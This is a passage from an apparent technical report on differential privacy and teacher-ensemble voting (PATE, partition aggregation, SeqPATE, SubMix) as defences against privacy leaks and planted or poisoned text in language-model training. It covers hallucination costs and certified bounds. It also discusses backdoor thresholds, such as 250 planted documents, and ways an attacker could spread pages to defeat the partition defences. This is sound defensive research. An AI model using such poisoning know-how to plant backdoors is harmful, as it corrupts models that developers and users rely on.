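DP can make a model say more false things about rare subjects. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were created after the model's original training. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article.

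They scored the results with FactScore, which uses a language model to split a text into individual claims and check each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |

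On AI subjects, fine-tuning with differential privacy (DP) at an epsilon of 8 left the model no more accurate than if it had never seen the articles. On science subjects, the same fine-tuning still improved accuracy somewhat. The drops in accuracy from DP were statistically significant except for AI articles at an epsilon of 16. Five graduate students also rated claims from some of the AI articles. They found less support for the DP model's claims, though they often disagreed with FactScore about individual claims.

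One of the subjects was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that discovers algorithms. The model trained without DP wrongly described AlphaEvolve as a scientific system that generates the structures of organic molecules. Both DP models described it as a shooter video game, and one gave details of the missions and weapons.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with ordinary models, this time without any fine-tuning.

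| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored below both newer models on every set. Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it trained on the same mixture of text, though it has about twice as many parameters. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released before any of the articles were written. GPT-2 was well behind VaultGemma on AI subjects, so DP did not completely stop VaultGemma from learning about recent events.

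The likely cause is that DP makes a model less certain about the next token. An ordinary model might give the right token a probability of 80%, while a DP model might give it 40% and spread the rest over dozens of others. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability in the fine-tuned models, and found that the number rose as epsilon fell.

Always choosing the most likely word wouldn't fully solve this. On text from the original pretraining data, DP fine-tuning flattened the word probabilities but kept their ranking, and false statements hardly increased. On the new articles it also changed the ranking, so the most likely word could be wrong.

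### How often a fact has to recur

To test how often a fact must be repeated for a DP model to learn it, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained GPT-2 on them. Each fact appeared 1 to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. They counted a fact as learned if the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without DP, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total, for the model to learn it. With an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned nothing, even at 60 repetitions per pass. A GPT-2 trained from random weights needed more repetition than the pretrained one, and learned nothing when epsilon was below 1,311.

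These thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma. The experiment's dataset contained only about 580 examples, in batches of 64, so the noise was far larger relative to the training signal than in VaultGemma's training. VaultGemma has an epsilon of 2 and still answers 11% of TriviaQA questions. But the experiment does show that a fact that makes up a tenth of a small dataset can disappear completely, which is a warning to anyone fine-tuning a model with DP on a few hundred medical records.

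### Rare truths and popular errors

Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma retains essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. This applies to false claims as well as true ones. DP reduces the influence of a lone page of medical fraud and a lone page of careful research equally, and it does little to weaken a myth that thousands of sites repeat.

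Differential privacy (DP) could even make a model more likely to repeat a myth. A correction usually appears on only a few pages at first, while the old error is still on thousands. An ordinary model might learn both and answer a carefully worded question correctly, but a DP model might learn only the error. For instance, few pages listed Algeria instead of Sudan as Africa's largest country in the first weeks after South Sudan's independence.

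The same reasoning suggests that DP would do little about abusive language, which a model can learn from millions of ordinary pages, or about a propaganda network with tens of thousands of pages in the crawl. It might hide a weapons protocol that exists in one place, but the threat papers behind WMDP number more than 24,000, and much of their content probably appears in several of them. If DP did hide such a protocol, it would also hide any rare virology that a vaccine researcher needs.

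A developer could make the guarantee more relevant to planted text by changing what it protects. Deduplication before training would leave fewer copies of each document, so the limit on one sequence's influence would come closer to a limit on one text's influence. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together when it is clear who wrote what. For web pages, a developer could similarly treat everything from one site as a single example, so that an attacker with 250 pages on one site would have no more influence than differential privacy allows for one example.

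Treating each site as one protected unit also has drawbacks. An attacker could spread the pages over many sites, as the Pravda network already does. The corpus would also contain far fewer protected units, and McKenna and colleagues found that fewer units mean more noise for the same epsilon. DP would limit Wikipedia's influence as strictly as that of a single spam blog, because all of Wikipedia would count as one site.

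## Voting teachers, which combine distillation with differential privacy

DP-SGD, the method behind VaultGemma, adds noise to every step of training. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) instead adds noise to a vote among teacher models. A developer trains many teachers on separate parts of the data, then trains a student using only the answers that win the vote. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues proposed PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) to protect data such as medical records. It should also limit the effect of planted text, because a document in one part of the data can influence only one teacher. PATE works well for classifying small images, but text is much harder, and there seems to be no published test of it in pretraining.

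### How the vote works

1. The developer splits the training data into parts that don't overlap.
2. The developer trains one teacher on each part, using any training method.
3. Each teacher labels an input from a separate, unlabelled dataset that contains nothing private.
4. A program counts the votes for each label, adds random noise to each count, and outputs the label with the highest total.
5. The developer repeats this for a limited number of inputs, trains a student on the results, and releases only the student.

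In this invented example, 100 teachers judge whether a forum post is abusive, and 90 vote "harmless" while 10 vote "abusive". Changing one document changes at most one teacher, so the majority can shrink only to 89 to 11. Without noise, an attacker would need to switch 41 votes to reverse the result. If the vote were 52 to 48, three would be enough. A single document could reverse the result only if the vote were tied, or if it were 51 to 49 and the tie-breaking rule favoured the losing label.

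A reversal like that could reveal that the document was in the data, which is why PATE adds noise. Papernot and colleagues used noise with a scale of 20 votes. With two labels and a margin of $m$ votes, the chance that the losing label wins is

$$\frac{2 + m/20}{4\,e^{m/20}}$$

| Vote | Chance that the losing label wins | The same, after one teacher switches to it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
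| 52 to 48 | 45.0% | 47.5% |

The changed document makes little difference in either case, but the outcome of the second vote is close to random, so its label is of little use to the student.

Each label has an epsilon of at most 0.1, and the total grows with every label the student receives. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduces the total by skipping close votes. The program checks, again with some noise, whether enough teachers, about 60 to 80%, chose the winning label. It would usually skip a 52 to 48 vote. Close votes use up the most privacy and are the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them improves both privacy and accuracy.

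### Results with images

The early experiments used small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and 150 printed symbols (Glyph). The table compares the students with ordinary models trained on the private data.

| Dataset | Year | Teachers | Epsilon | Student accuracy | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2016 | 250 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 250 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
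| SVHN | 2016 | 250 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | 2018 | 250 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | 2018 | 5,000 | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

These students lost much less accuracy than VaultGemma. The 2016 MNIST student needed only 100 labels from the teachers because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled images. It was more accurate than the teachers, which averaged 84%, and their noisy vote, which reached 93%.

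The low epsilons depend on the teachers agreeing. In the 2016 experiments, the gap in votes between the top two labels averaged more than 60% of the number of teachers. A calculation that ignored this agreement would have given an epsilon of 5.8 for MNIST and 26 for SVHN. The student lost nine points of accuracy on Glyph, a harder test with many more labels and mistakes in at least 10% of the data.

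### Certifying a vote against planted examples

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used a similar vote purely as a defence against poisoning, without the noise or the student. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to a part. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one model and at most one vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is certain to survive

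$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, the margin counts as one vote smaller.

A 90 to 10 vote therefore survives 40 planted examples, and a 52 to 48 vote survives two. Under the less favourable tie rule, each survives one fewer. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the edited version may be assigned to a different part of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the attacker can't make the trigger work without planting training data.

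The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples that the vote provably withstands on at least half of the test images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
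| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows larger voting margins but leaves each model with less data. This is worthwhile on MNIST, where 3,000 models are trained on about 20 digits each and their combined vote still works well. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 reduces accuracy and weakens the privacy guarantee.

More elaborate voting schemes may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees than simpler voting by reusing each example in several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible. Large improvements would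 then have to come from models that need less data.

### Documents spread over many parts

The number of planted documents that the vote is guaranteed to withstand can never exceed half the number of parts. A developer would need at least 500 parts and a unanimous vote to guarantee protection against 250 planted documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in pretraining.

With 100 parts, 250 differently worded documents would land in about 92 of them. The guarantee is based on the assumption that one planted document can give an attacker full control of a model, so it would no longer rule out any outcome. Exact copies are less of a threat, because the hash function sends them all to the same part.

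That assumption is very pessimistic for language models. Souly and colleagues found that 100 planted documents didn't reliably create a backdoor, and here each model would see only two or three. If every model needed about 250, an attacker would have to plant at least 12,750 documents to control 51 of the 100 models. Voting might therefore protect a language model much better than anyone can prove, but this is a guess from experiments on single models.

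Voting, like DP-SGD, would do much less against text that is already common. The roughly 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl would average about 400 per part, enough to reach every teacher.

### From labels to words

In text generation, the teachers vote on each next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and PATE adds noise to every token's vote count. With 50,000 tokens and a noise scale of 20, the largest noise value would typically be about 200, so some random token would usually win even if all 100 teachers in the example agreed on a word.

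Teachers also agree less often on the next word than on an image's label. A picture of a 7 has one right label, but "The ferry docked at" could continue with "noon", "dawn" or "Dover". Each token is a separate query that uses up some of the privacy budget. The 2016 student for house numbers needed 1,000 labels, which at one label per token would cover about one web page of text.

In *SeqPATE*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2022) changed the method to deal with these problems. They fine-tuned 2,000 copies of GPT-2 on separate parts of a private dataset and averaged the copies' probabilities instead of counting votes, so that one teacher could shift a word's average probability by at most 1/2,000. They added noise to the averages and dropped words to which the student already gave a low probability, which removed most of the noisy candidates. They also used the teachers only where the student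 predicted poorly.

The table gives perplexity on flight-booking conversations and European Parliament speeches. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Both private methods have an epsilon of 3.

| Model | Flight bookings | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, without the private data | 63.16 | 57.40 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on text it wrote from public openings | 19.39 | 45.40 |
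| Best version of DP-SGD | 11.17 | 35.77 |
| SeqPATE | 8.00 | 33.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the private data | 3.88 | 23.25 |

SeqPATE beat DP-SGD but was still far behind ordinary fine-tuning. Returning to counting votes raised perplexity on the flight bookings from 8.00 to 11.96. SeqPATE's advantage over DP-SGD disappeared at epsilons above 10, because a student loses some of what its teachers learned even when there is almost no noise.

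*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) avoids adding noise by falling back on a public model. It divides the private text into parts, splits each part in half, and fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each half. If the two copies from a part predict similar next words, they have probably learned something general, so Submix gives their predictions more weight. If their predictions differ, one copy may have memorized something, so Submix relies more on the original GPT-2.

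On Wikipedia text, SubMix lowered perplexity from 37.5 to 26.9 over 1,024 tokens, compared with 20.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. The voting rule from the 2018 PATE paper gave no improvement over the original GPT-2, even for a single token. The comparison somewhat favours SubMix because it uses a looser definition of privacy than the other methods.

SubMix also has to stop using the private models once its privacy allowance runs out. The method could suit a company that answers a limited number of queries on its own servers, but not a developer who wants to release the weights.

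The guarantees in both experiments cover only the private text used for fine-tuning, so they don't protect against what was in GPT-2's pretraining data. If someone had planted a backdoor in the web pages that GPT-2 learned from, every teacher would start with the same backdoor, and they could all vote for the output it triggers.

### Private synthetic text

More recent research often uses private data to produce artificial documents that a company can share or train on. *Hot PATE* (2023) describes a version in which the teachers can all be the same language model, each with different private records in its prompt. This avoids training and storing thousands of models. At each step, the method combines the teachers' next-token probabilities to choose one token.

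*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) reports producing 100 to 1,000 times as much text as earlier work of this kind. Part of the gain comes from taking predictable tokens, such as the punctuation in a structured record, from a public model, because these tokens use none of the privacy budget. But every other token still uses some of it, and the results remain worse than those of fine-tuning with differential privacy.

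A developer can also combine distillation with DP without a vote. In *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation* (2024), a teacher with 774 million parameters generated 200,000 to 400,000 synthetic samples per dataset, in the style of business reviews, patent abstracts and encyclopedia entries, to train a student about a tenth of its size. Because the student is trained only on the teacher's output, the teacher's DP guarantee also covers the student, no matter how much text the teacher generates.

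Research on private synthetic text has continued with *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025), *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) and *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026). The first is for data owners who can query a language model but can't train it or show it their private text. This is a different problem from cleaning a web corpus, because it starts from a pretrained model.

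### What voting would take at the size of a web corpus

A rough calculation suggests that a large company could afford a test in pretraining. Splitting 20 trillion tokens into 500 parts would give each teacher 40 billion, enough for a model with two billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 500 would take about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, slightly less than VaultGemma took. Having every teacher read a trillion tokens to teach a student would take about another eight times that amount.

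The teachers would be weak, however, and each would have seen only 0.2% of the corpus. A fact that appears on 100 pages would reach at most 100 of the 500 teachers. The correct answer could still win the vote if the other teachers' guesses were scattered over many wrong answers, but not if most of them had learned the same popular error. If the method skipped close votes, the student would probably not learn the fact.

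The developer could also assign whole websites to teachers instead of single pages. Tian and colleagues did something similar, giving all of a customer's conversations to one teacher in 96.6% of cases. Assigning whole websites has the same drawback as per-site protection in DP-SGD, since Wikipedia would get only one vote.

The student also needs text for the teachers to label. According to *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts*, PATE methods need public data from a similar domain to the private data. For a general-purpose model, that means text on almost every subject. If the developer took this text from the same crawl as the teachers' data, an attacker could plant documents in it too. A student that trained on the text itself as well as on the teachers' answers, as SeqPATE's does, could then learn from those documents directly.
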